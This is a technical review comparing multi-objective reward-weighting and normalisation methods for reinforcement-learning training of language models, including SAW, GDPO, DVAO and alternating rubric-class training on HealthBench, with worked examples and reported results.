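Models learn some objectives faster than others. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and scored each solution for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. When they trained on one objective at a time, conciseness peaked at about step 165 and clarity only after step 240. With fixed weights, an objective keeps the same weight after it has stopped improving.

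Lu and colleagues propose two methods that change only the reward. The weights never enter the model's input, although Lan and colleagues describe this work as conditioning the model on reward signals in the prompt.

In the hypervolume-guided method, the developer chooses the weights and the trainer leaves them alone. After each update, the trainer scores the policy on a validation set and computes $\Delta\mathrm{HV}$, the amount by which the new scores enlarge the hypervolume of the best policies so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next batch by

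$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\mathrm{HV})$$

The factor is 0.5 if the policy has made no progress and approaches 2 if it has made a lot. Because it is the same for all rollouts, it cancels out in GRPO's advantages, just as the division by total weight did in the worked example. Lu and colleagues still report differences under GRPO. Accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 when accuracy had half the weight, and fell from 0.832 to 0.825 when all objectives had equal weights. If these runs used the standard advantage formula, something else must have caused the differences, such as random variation between runs. In algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, the factor works much like a change in the learning rate.

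The gradient-based method does change the balance between objectives. It starts with equal weights and updates them at every step:

$$w_m\leftarrow\frac{w_m\exp(\eta I_m/\mu)}{\sum_k w_k\exp(\eta I_k/\mu)},\qquad I_m=g_m\cdot\sum_k g_k$$

Here $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how fast the weights move. The signal $I_m$ is high if objective $m$ has a large gradient or if improving it also helps the others. In the two-parameter example, the gradients add up to (5, 1), so $I_1=30$ and $I_2=-4$. This method would move weight towards objective 1, whereas multiple-gradient descent gives 84% of the weight to objective 2. The two can favour opposite objectives given the same gradients because this method favours objectives that still have much to gain, while multiple-gradient descent protects those that would otherwise lose.

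With GRPO, the gradient-based method reached an accuracy of 0.836, a clarity of 0.980 and an average length of 650 tokens. The best of three fixed weightings had the same accuracy, but its clarity was 0.948 and its solutions averaged 831 tokens. The weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2 during training, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. Under RLOO, a simpler algorithm, the method gave shorter and clearer solutions than the best fixed weighting but was slightly less accurate (0.820 against 0.830). The method was less effective on two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell whenever their answers became shorter.

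### Weights from the spread of the scores

Computing a gradient for each objective is slow. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use only the scores, which the trainer already has. For each objective, their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, computes the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores in the batch divided by their mean. The objective's weight is its share of the total:

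$$w_m=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_m}{\sum_k \mathrm{CV}_k},\qquad \mathrm{CV}_m=\frac{\operatorname{std}(r_m)}{\operatorname{mean}(r_m)}$$

The idea behind SAW is that once the model has learned an objective, nearly all responses score well on it and the remaining differences are mostly noise. In experiments where the model had to call external functions, the reward for correct calls levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the reward for correct formatting was still rising. SAW then put more weight on formatting, and the model learned it sooner.

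SAW's gains on the final benchmarks were modest. Under GRPO, it raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion-parameter one. On summaries scored out of 20, it raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80. The gradient-based method from Lu and colleagues did about as well on the summaries (18.76), but on tool calling it made each training step 159% to 189% slower, compared with less than 3% for SAW. He, Bi and colleagues tested only two objectives at a time.

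For a pass/fail criterion with pass rate $q$, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is 0.33 at a pass rate of 90%, 1 at 50% and 3 at 10%. SAW would therefore put the most weight on criteria that almost no response meets, even if they are trivial or nearly impossible. The weight would also depend on how a criterion is worded. "Avoids misinformation" with a pass rate of 90% would get a ninth of the weight of "contains misinformation" with a pass rate of 10%, although both describe the same responses.

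### A batch of 32 prompts

These methods track different signals, and some carry information from one step to the next:

| Method | Signal | Kept between steps | Extra gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-gradient descent and GAPO | direction and length of each objective's gradient | nothing | one per objective |
| Hypervolume-guided weighting | progress on validation scores | best scores so far | none |
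| Gradient-based weighting | dot product of each gradient with the sum of all gradients | the weights | one per objective |
| SAW | spread of each objective's scores, relative to their mean | nothing | none |

Lan and colleagues train on batches of 32 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 512 rollouts in total. Suppose that every prompt has eight criteria and that no two prompts in the batch share one. The batch then has 256 objectives:

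| | Three fixed objectives | Eight criteria per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives in the batch | 3 | 256 |
| Rollouts scored on each objective | 512 | 16 |
| Backward passes, one per objective | 3 | 256 |
| Rollouts processed in those passes | 1,536 | 4,096 |

With 16 rollouts instead of 512, the standard error of an estimate is about 5.7 times as large, other things being equal. SAW's weights would depend heavily on single verdicts. For example, the coefficient of variation is 3.87 if one of the 16 rollouts meets a criterion and 2.65 if two do.

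Many of the gradients would also be zero, because a criterion's advantages are all zero when all 16 rollouts meet it or none does. If the policy meets a criterion 95% of the time, all 16 rollouts will meet it in 44% of groups. With 256 criteria, there will almost certainly be some on which all 16 rollouts get the same verdict. Multiple-gradient descent looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients, so it would put all the weight on one or more of these criteria, and the update would be zero. GAPO would have to divide zero by zero. A trainer could leave out these criteria, but multiple-gradient descent would still favour the shortest of the remaining gradients.

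Together, the 256 backward passes process only eight times as many rollouts as an ordinary update, because each criterion's gradient needs just the 16 rollouts from its own prompt. That much computation is demanding but possible. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The full gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model for 256 criteria, at two bytes per number, would take up about 3.6 terabytes. Even with two objectives, Li and colleagues used only the last layer's gradients to save memory, and Lu and colleagues used only the middle layers' gradients with three.

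Running weights have a different problem, which is that the trainer would rarely update the weight of a criterion that applies to only one prompt. With 4,000 training prompts and 32 per batch, each prompt comes up once every 125 batches. After 15 passes through the data, the trainer would have updated that criterion's weight 15 times, compared with 1,875 times for a fixed objective. Each update would also rely on a weight last set 125 batches earlier, for a policy that has since changed. If all the weights must add up to 1, a criterion's weight would fall between visits whenever the weights of other prompts' criteria rose, even though the trainer had no new measurement of that criterion. The problem would be smaller for criteria that recur across prompts. In ClinConsensus, a criterion that occurs in 20 of the 2,500 cases would come up about once every four batches.

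The hypervolume-guided method breaks down sooner. Lu and colleagues use an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and a validation set of 1,000 prompts with eight criteria each has 8,000 objectives. Even if the hypervolume could be computed, it would mean little, because almost every new policy would do better than its predecessors on at least one criterion and would therefore count as progress.

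Finally, comparing criteria across prompts can lead to trade-offs that nobody asked for. Multiple-gradient descent makes all criteria with positive weights improve by the same amount. On Prompts A and B, this could slow progress on stating a drug interaction correctly to match progress on keeping letters under 150 words.

### What still works

Lan and colleagues' claim that such methods cannot be applied directly is therefore strongest for methods that keep a weight or a record of past scores for each objective. A method that keeps neither from one step to the next can work within one prompt's group of responses, as GRPO does.

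SAW is easy to adapt in this way. On Prompt A, two of the four rollouts state the interaction correctly, two ask which medicine the user takes, and three use plain language, so the coefficients of variation are 1, 1 and 0.58. Multiplying these by fixed priorities, such as the rubric's weights of 5, 3 and 2, gives 5, 3 and about 1.15. The advantages of the four rollouts become 0.05, −0.25, 1.50 and −1.30. The first two rollouts no longer tie, and the one with the correct drug advice now has the higher advantage. That ordering is a coincidence, because SAW reduces the weight of whichever criterion most rollouts meet. If three rollouts had stated the interaction correctly and only two had used plain language, SAW would have reduced the weight for correctness instead. He, Bi and colleagues deliberately use the whole batch to average out differences between questions, and leave weighting within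 groups to future work.

A trainer could also combine gradients within a group, but would have to be careful about how it applies the rubric's weights. Multiplying a criterion's score by 5 makes its gradient five times as long. GAPO with $p=1$ removes that factor when it normalises the gradients. Multiple-gradient descent tends to give longer gradients less weight, so an important criterion could end up with less influence than a minor one. P-GAPO avoids these problems by applying the weights after normalising. None of the experiments above tested these gradient methods on rubrics.

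The other way to get enough data is to pool criteria from many prompts into shared classes. Lan and colleagues count accuracy criteria in 1,491 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and instruction-following criteria in 4,536. A random batch of 32 conversations would contain about 10 with accuracy criteria and 29 with instruction-following criteria, or roughly 150 and 460 rollouts. With HealthBench's five classes, the trainer would need only five gradients per batch and could update a running weight for each class at almost every step.

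## Does normalising each reward separately fail too?

Lan and colleagues' claim also covers per-reward normalisation, a simpler method that needs no extra gradients and keeps no weights from one prompt to the next. It standardises the scores on each objective within the group and then adds them up, whereas GRPO adds the scores before standardising. *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization; Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposed it as a replacement for GRPO whenever a model trains on several rewards.

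### What standardising the sum loses

Liu and colleagues start with a group of two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference. (Liu and colleagues divide by the number of rollouts minus one when they compute the standard deviation. With the convention of the worked example, both pairs would be −1 and 1.)

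They call it reward collapse when different combinations of scores get identical advantages. They think a rollout that earns both rewards when the other earns neither should get a larger advantage than one that leads by only one reward.

In this example, the better rollout gets the higher advantage either way, and only the strength of the update is lost. The tie between rollouts 1 and 2 on Prompt A is a different kind of collapse, because both get the same advantage. Rubrics with equal weights make such ties likely. For example, eleven equally weighted criteria allow 2,048 patterns of verdicts but only 12 totals.

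### How GDPO computes an advantage

GDPO replaces the single standardisation in GRPO with three steps:

1. For each reward $k$, the trainer standardises the scores within the prompt's group:

$$A_{i,k}=\frac{r_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}$$

2. It adds up the results for each rollout, using the developer's weights:

$$S_i=\sum_k w_k A_{i,k}$$

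3. It standardises these sums over all rollouts in the batch, across all prompts.

The third step keeps the advantages from growing as a developer adds rewards. The sums in every group already average zero, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing, and the step only divides every sum by the same number. Liu and colleagues report that training sometimes failed to converge without this step.

In the two-rollout example, totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41 after the second step, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO therefore restores the difference in strength.

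Normalising each reward separately can also separate tied rollouts, depending on the scores. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts that all have a total of 1. The first two earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, although Liu and colleagues state that the advantages are non-zero. The standardised scores are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 on the second, so each rollout's two scores sum to zero.

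Within one group, GDPO is still a weighted sum, because dividing the scores on reward $k$ by their standard deviation $\sigma_k$ has the same effect as replacing the weight $w_k$ with $w_k/\sigma_k$. This can break a tie only if the standard deviations differ. Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages each method can produce and find far more for GDPO than for GRPO. But the extra distinctions come from how many rollouts happened to earn each reward, which may be unrelated to how good a response is.

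### Results with two and three rewards

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models to call external functions, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct formatting. They used four rollouts per question and averaged the results over five runs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.81% accuracy with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.66% of answers correctly with GDPO and 76.33% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's advantage was 1.67 percentage points in accuracy and 0.59 in correct formatting.

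Collapse may not be the main reason for these gains. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could vary six times as widely in a plain sum. Standardising each reward also removes that imbalance. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the difference between totals of 1 and 2. That model got the format right 0% of the time.

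The second task was competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the results on AIME, an American mathematics competition:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
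| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, both methods made the models' answers much shorter but less accurate, and GDPO reduced accuracy less than GRPO. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and equal in one.

For programming, Liu and colleagues added a third reward for code that runs without errors. GDPO's pass rates were close to GRPO's on all four benchmarks (both reached 65.6% on CodeContests), but its programs had fewer errors and its responses stayed within the length limit more often. They tried at most three rewards, and every prompt had the same ones.

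### Weights and conditioned rewards

Length is much easier to learn than mathematics, and small reductions in the length reward's weight had little effect. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of over-long answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

Giving the length reward only to responses with correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this condition raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training, but also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with the same condition reached 53.3% accuracy, with 29.2% of answers over the limit.

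### Per-reward normalisation on Prompt A

The first step of GDPO, like GRPO, compares only rollouts for the same prompt, so it works for any rubric. Lan and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong if it means that the method cannot be run. The problems arise from how the normalised rewards behave after this step. Liu and colleagues do not discuss these problems because they tested a short, fixed list of rewards, but the calculations below follow from their formulas.

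On Prompt A, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two steps give:

| Rollout | States the interaction correctly | Asks which medicine | Uses plain language | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.58 | −0.68 |

Rollouts 1 and 2 no longer tie, but rollout 2, which gives the wrong drug advice, is now ahead. Only rollout 1 failed to use plain language, and this normalisation penalises a failure more heavily when only one rollout has it than when half the group does. Dividing the original weights of 5, 3 and 2 by the standard deviations gives 10, 6 and 4.6, so correctness now counts for slightly less than the other two objectives combined. The version of SAW adapted to a single group broke the same tie in favour of rollout 1.

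A conditioned reward would break the tie here. If plain language counted only in a response that states the interaction correctly, the weighted sums of the normalised rewards would be 0.08, −0.32, 1.15 and −0.92, and the correct rollout would score highest. But the ordinary weighted-sum reward would also break the tie under this condition, with rewards of 0.5, 0.3, 1.0 and 0, so the improvement comes from the condition. Someone has to choose that condition for each prompt, whereas one rule covered every problem in the mathematics experiments.

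### Rare passes and judge errors

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts in a group that meet a criterion. The standard deviation of the verdicts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so after standardisation a rollout that meets the criterion gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and one that fails it gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of 16, this gives:

| Rollouts that meet the criterion | Score for meeting it | Score for failing it | Difference |
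|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 4.13 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 4.13 |

A large advantage for a rare success can be useful. If only one response in 16 includes an important warning, training should make that response more likely. GRPO likewise gives the only correct solution to a mathematics problem among 16 attempts an advantage of 3.87. But a program checks the mathematics answer, while a judge scores the rubric, and a response that the judge passes by mistake gets the same large advantage as a real success.

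Suppose no rollout meets a certain criterion, but the judge wrongly passes 2% of responses on it. In about 24% of groups, exactly one rollout would receive a false pass. After per-reward normalisation, that pass would add 4.13 to the rollout's score relative to a fail, while a pass on an equally weighted criterion that half the group met would add 2. The rollout would therefore rank above an otherwise identical one that met two more criteria of the second kind. In an ordinary sum with equal weights, the false pass would offset only one of them. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) lists the averaging out of independent errors across equally weighted criteria as an advantage of the weighted sum. Per-reward normalisation weakens that protection, because it gives the most influence to criteria where the fewest verdicts differ from the majority.

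The same arithmetic may explain why GDPO enforced the length limit so strictly. Once only one response in a group of 16 is too long, its normalised length reward is −3.87. If that response is correct and half the group is correct, its normalised rewards sum to −2.87, compared with −0.74 for a short wrong answer. GRPO would give both responses the same advantage, since each earned one of the two rewards.

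### Criteria on which all rollouts agree

A criterion is saturated in a group if all rollouts meet it, dead if none do, and mixed if only some do. With the usual small constant in the denominator, saturated and dead criteria give every rollout a score of zero. This is harmless in itself, because these criteria have no effect under the weighted-sum reward either.

The sudden change when the last rollout meets a criterion is a bigger problem. When 15 of 16 rollouts meet a criterion, the normalised reward for meeting it is 4.13 higher than for failing it, a larger gap than when the rollouts are more evenly split. If the last rollout meets it too, the gap drops to zero. Take again a criterion that the policy meets 95% of the time. All 16 rollouts meet it in 44% of groups, and in another 37% a single rollout fails it and gets −3.87. The criterion's influence would jump between zero and its maximum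 from one group to the next, although the policy's ability had not changed.

Some judges return a graded score or a probability, and standardising these scores stretches even tiny differences to full size. Some levelling may still be justified. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) argues that the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet criteria can be wider for some criteria than for others, so equal weights produce unequal gains, though equalising the gains may not improve the ranking of responses.

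### Long and short rubrics

The last step of GDPO depends on a fixed objective set. Each standardised mixed criterion has a standard deviation of 1. If a prompt has $K$ such criteria, all independent and equally weighted, their sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{K}$. With three rewards on every prompt, the sums have about the same spread everywhere, and dividing by one number for the whole batch makes sense. With rubrics, $K$ varies:

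| Independent mixed criteria | Spread of the sum | Spread of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 18 | 4.24 | 0.24 |

Dividing both prompts' sums by the same number doesn't change their ratio. The advantages on the prompt with 18 criteria are therefore three times as large as those on the prompt with 2, and the longer rubric has about three times as much influence on the policy. Averaging the criteria, or using weights that add up to 1, reverses the bias and gives the shorter rubric three times the influence.

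Real criteria are rarely independent. If a good response tends to meet many of them at once, summing favours the long rubric even more, by up to nine times when all criteria always agree. In that case, averaging would treat the two prompts equally. Only mixed criteria count towards $K$, so a long rubric also loses influence as the policy learns to meet its criteria. Rubric writers set weights within a prompt, and they have no reason to expect that adding a minor criterion will change how much the whole prompt counts. This is a reason not to give longer rubrics more weight, although they arguably merit it because they contain more information.

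GRPO avoids this problem because it standardises the total within each group. A trainer could do the same after the second step of GDPO, instead of the batch-wise step. But this would not change the order of the rollouts, so the wrong drug advice on Prompt A would still rank above the correct advice.

### Weights based on variance

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, keep the standardised rewards but weight each one by its spread within the group. The method, Dynamic Variance-adaptive Advantage Optimization, computes

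$$A_i^{\mathrm{DVAO}}=\sum_k \tilde w_k A_{i,k},\qquad \tilde w_k=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

The idea is that large differences between rollouts on a reward are a strong learning signal, while small ones are mostly noise. Jiang and colleagues prove that no advantage is larger in magnitude than the one GRPO would compute from the weighted sum, which should prevent overly large updates.

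The formula simplifies, although Jiang and colleagues do not write it this way. $A_{i,k}$ contains a division by $\sigma_k$, and the new weight multiplies by $\sigma_k$ again, so the two cancel:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{DVAO}}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}$$

Here $r_i$ is the ordinary weighted sum of the rewards. DVAO therefore ranks the rollouts for a prompt as GRPO does and changes only the size of that prompt's update. On Prompt A, the advantages are −0.10, −0.10, 0.92 and −0.72, which are GRPO's values multiplied by 0.59, so rollouts 1 and 2 tie again. Prompts get larger updates when their criteria agree than when they conflict.

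For rubrics, this would largely solve the problem with rare passes, because each pass would again count in proportion to its criterion's weight in the rubric. If the rollouts differ on only one criterion, though, a lone pass in 16 still gets an advantage of 3.87, as it would under GRPO. A criterion's influence fades gradually as its pass rate approaches 0 or 1, and the formula is undefined only when the rollouts agree on every criterion. The bias from rubric length remains. With independent, equally weighted criteria that have the same pass rate, the spread of DVAO's advantages is $1/\sqrt{K}$, so a prompt with 2 criteria would still weigh three times as much as one with 18. Standardising again within the group would remove that bias, but it would turn the method into GRPO with the weighted-sum reward.

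Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two rewards at a time. They trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics with a length limit and Qwen2.5-Instruct models on function calls with a required format. These are the averages for the smaller model in each task:

| Method | Maths: accuracy | Maths: within length limit | Function calls: accuracy | Function calls: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
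| Before training | 25.78% | 90.41% | 36.10% | 5.66% |
| GRPO on the weighted sum | 38.99% | 96.39% | 51.02% | 60.48% |
| Per-reward normalisation, no batch-wise step | 38.75% | 96.23% | 53.47% | 64.69% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 97.81% | 52.73% | 65.88% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 99.91% | 56.66% | 76.65% |

With the larger models, DVAO also beat GRPO applied to the weighted sum, by 1.23 percentage points of accuracy in mathematics and 4.62 in function calls. If the code follows the published formula, both methods rank the rollouts identically, so these gains can come only from the size of each prompt's update or from chance. The comparison uses only one trained model per method.

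Training with GDPO left the model far less accurate in mathematics than it was before. The larger model's accuracy also collapsed, to 14.69%. Per-reward normalisation without the batch-wise step did not cause a collapse, which suggests that the batch-wise step was responsible. But Liu and colleagues found that leaving this step out made training less stable. The two teams used different models and training data, and neither explains the disagreement.

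### Trials where the objectives vary

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied per-reward normalisation to prompt-specific criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, using 50,248 examples with about seven criteria each. The trainer standardises the verdicts on each criterion within the group, then adds them up with weights that sum to 1. A separate standardised reward covers the final answer. Where the judge can identify the sentence that supports a verdict, only the tokens up to the end of that sentence receive the credit.

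This model averaged 68.04 on four general and academic benchmarks. Training on an ordinary weighted sum of the same kinds of criteria, combined with the answer reward, gave 67.74, and training on the answer reward alone gave 66.25. The method therefore works with rubrics that change between prompts and doesn't ruin training. But Tian and colleagues say that its 0.30-point gain over the weighted sum reflects both normalising each criterion separately and assigning credit more precisely. They report no run with only one of the two, so their experiment doesn't show whether separate normalisation helps.

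They also say that normalising the weights keeps rewards comparable across examples. This fixes the range of the rubric score, but the spread of the combined advantages would still depend on the number of criteria, as the calculation for averages shows.

Normalisation can also act on sets of criteria. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) uses a language model to assign each criterion to one of a few broad qualities, such as factual reliability or communication style. A single prompt covers only two to five of these qualities. The trainer computes a score for each quality present, standardises it within the group of responses, averages the results with equal weights and standardises the average within the group again. This last step removes the bias from rubric length. Combining several verdicts into one score also makes lone passes rarer, at least when a quality has several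 criteria.

They trained Qwen3-4B with eight rollouts per prompt and averaged test scores over the last third of training. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended chat, their method scored 72.46, compared with 67.41 for the ordinary rubric reward. On HealthBench, the scores were 55.68 and 53.76. A version that averaged the scores for each quality without standardising them scored only 64.76 on Arena-Hard, so in this set-up the method needed normalisation to beat the ordinary reward on that test.

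However, equal weights can remove the author's extra weight on correctness. If each of Prompt A's three criteria belonged to a different quality, the method would give advantages of −1.00, 0.33, 1.49 and −0.82. Training would then encourage rollout 2, which gives wrong drug advice, and discourage the correct rollout 1 more than any other.

Other designs change which scores are normalised together. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes standardising each constraint over all tokens of all rollouts before averaging. *PAPO* (2026) also normalises separately, but its rubric gives each mathematical solution one overall score of 0, 0.5 or 1, so the number of objectives never changes.

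In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to modify molecules for drug design, where each task involves three to five of ten chemical properties. A modification succeeds if it improves the deficient properties and preserves the rest. The model succeeded in 33.7% of cases before reinforcement learning. Training with GRPO on the average of the property scores lowered this to 24.2%, and GDPO with plain averaging lowered it to 9.5%.

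Gao and colleagues blame the averaging, which lets a model make up for failures on hard properties with gains on easy ones. When they combined GDPO's standardised scores using a formula that emphasises a molecule's worst property, success rose to 37.3%. Rescaling the properties beforehand, so that reaching each target earned a comparable score, raised it to 47.0%. GRPO reached 48.9% with the same rescaling and a geometric mean, so normalising the scores separately brought no further gain in this measure once they were suitably combined.

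## Can criteria be mapped to a small set of shared classes?

A trainer can sort all criteria into a few broad classes and score each response once per class, so that the same objectives recur from prompt to prompt. Lan and colleagues do this in their method, Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Rewards, which trains on one class at a time instead of adding up the class scores.

### The score for a class

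The method uses HealthBench's five classes. Let $C_m$ be the criteria in a prompt's rubric that belong to class $m$. The reward for that class is the weighted sum over those criteria alone:

$$r_m(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k\in C_m}w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k\in C_m}w_k}$$

This turns rubrics of any length into at most five scores, each with a name that stays the same across prompts. The criteria of Prompts A and B could map to the classes like this:

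| Class | Prompt A (supplement) | Prompt B (letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | none | asks for a repair by a named date |
| Accuracy | states the interaction correctly | none |
| Instruction following | none | stays under 150 words |
| Context awareness | asks which medicine | none |
| Communication quality | uses plain language | none |

The word limit is classed under instruction following because the user asked for a short letter, but it could just as well be classed under communication quality.

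A running weight for accuracy would now affect the drug advice and not the letter, so the meanings no longer conflict between these two prompts. But the prompts share no classes, and each leaves some classes empty.

### One class per epoch

Training then goes through the classes in turn:

1. The developer chooses an order. The main experiments used completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality.
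2. For one epoch, a full pass through the training prompts, the judge checks only the criteria in the active class.
3. GRPO computes the advantages from that class's reward alone.
4. The next epoch moves on to the next class and continues from the updated policy.

Each of Prompt A's classes contains a single criterion, so the advantages in each epoch are the same standardised scores as in the GDPO calculation. Without the rubric's weights, they add up differently:

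| Rollout | Accuracy epoch | Context awareness epoch | Communication quality epoch | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct, technical, doesn't ask) | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.73 | −1.73 |
| 2 (wrong, plain, asks) | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 3 (meets everything) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| 4 (wrong, plain, doesn't ask) | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.58 | −1.42 |

In the accuracy epoch, training encourages the correct rollout 1 and discourages rollout 2, which the weighted sum couldn't do. In the other two epochs it does the opposite. Rollout 1 has the lowest sum in the last column, though these sums are only a rough guide because the policy generates new rollouts in every epoch.

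The rubric's weights of 5, 3 and 2 no longer have any effect, because this method compares weights only within a class and gives every class a full epoch. Over a whole cycle, plain language therefore counts about as much as correct drug advice. A developer could give accuracy more epochs, but that would apply to all prompts, whereas rubric authors set weights for each prompt.

### Results on HealthBench

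On HealthBench, Lan and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on the weighted-sum reward. Qwen3-32B was the judge in both. They ran five seeds, and both methods used the same number of prompts per epoch and made the same number of updates. The first four rows below are their main results, and the last two come from a check on other model families:

| Model | Score, weighted sum | Score, alternating | Seconds per step, weighted sum | Seconds per step, alternating |
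|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 | 220 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 | 260 | 120 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 | 290 | 140 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 | 340 | 180 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.696 | 0.716 | 310 | 160 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.701 | 0.724 | 300 | 150 |

The score rose in every comparison, but only by 0.011 to 0.026. Two variants of GRPO gave similar gains on Qwen3-8B, where the score rose from 0.748 to 0.759 with GSPO and from 0.752 to 0.764 with DAPO.

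The reported standard errors make it hard to say how certain these gains are. They range from 0.08 to 0.18 in one place and reach 1.67 in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.08 would be larger than any of the gains, and 1.67 would make no sense. If the errors are in percentage points, the gains would be well beyond what chance would explain under the smaller errors, but an error of 1.67 would be about as large as a typical gain.

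The time saving is much clearer. The judge checks one criterion per call, so fewer active criteria mean fewer calls. An epoch on whole rubrics took about 37,000 seconds, compared with 17,000 for completeness, 15,000 for accuracy and 3,800 for instruction following.

Yazdani and colleagues reduce the number of criteria judged in a different way. They pick each next criterion by how much its verdict is expected to reveal about the response's quality, given the verdicts so far. They left 21% of criteria unjudged, and the resulting advantages had a mean correlation of 95% with those that GRPO computes from the full rubric. This method saves less and assumes that all criteria measure one shared quality, but it doesn't leave out any part of the rubric for a whole epoch.

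### The order of the classes

The order of the epochs affects the result. Lan and colleagues first tried three orders on the same task and got different training curves. They then developed a search that chooses the class before each epoch:

1. Starting from the current policy, the trainer makes one copy per class and trains each copy on its class, using a share $p$ of the training data.
2. It evaluates the copies and picks the class whose copy scored best.
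3. It goes back to the current policy and trains it on the chosen class with all the data.

With Qwen3-4B and 15 epochs, five randomly chosen fixed orders averaged 0.712. The search raised this to 0.718 with $p=10\%$, 0.738 with 20% and 0.746 with 30%. The 0.034 gain at 30% is larger than the 0.026 this model gained from switching from the weighted sum to alternation.

The search could choose the same class repeatedly, but it used every class exactly three times with all three values of $p$. Choosing classes at random would produce such an even split about 0.6% of the time. Perhaps a class has less left to gain just after an epoch of training on it, so the search moves on to the others. In any case, the improvement can't come from giving important classes more epochs.

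Lan and colleagues put the search's overhead at a factor of $1+p$, which is right for elapsed time if all five copies train in parallel. Total computation grows faster. At $p=30\%$, the five copies process 1.5 epochs' worth of prompts before each real epoch, so training takes 2.5 times as much computation as it would without the search. This cancels most or all of what alternation saves over the weighted sum.

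A more serious doubt is which data the search uses to compare the copies. The experiment has a training set and a test set, but no validation set for choosing between checkpoints. If the search compares copies on the 1,000 test conversations, it uses 75 test scores over a run and keeps the best of five each time. The final score would then be too high by an unknown amount, and the gain from searching would be weaker evidence than the main results, which used an order fixed in advance.

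### Classes assigned by a model

The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench come with class labels, but most rubrics don't. Lan and colleagues therefore also had a language model assign the classes. The model reads the conversation, the criteria and a worked example, and must give each criterion exactly one class, choosing the closest if none fits. Models trained with these labels scored slightly lower than those trained with the original labels at each model size, but still higher than those trained with the weighted sum. The method evidently still works with some labeling mistakes, at least when the classes suit the data.

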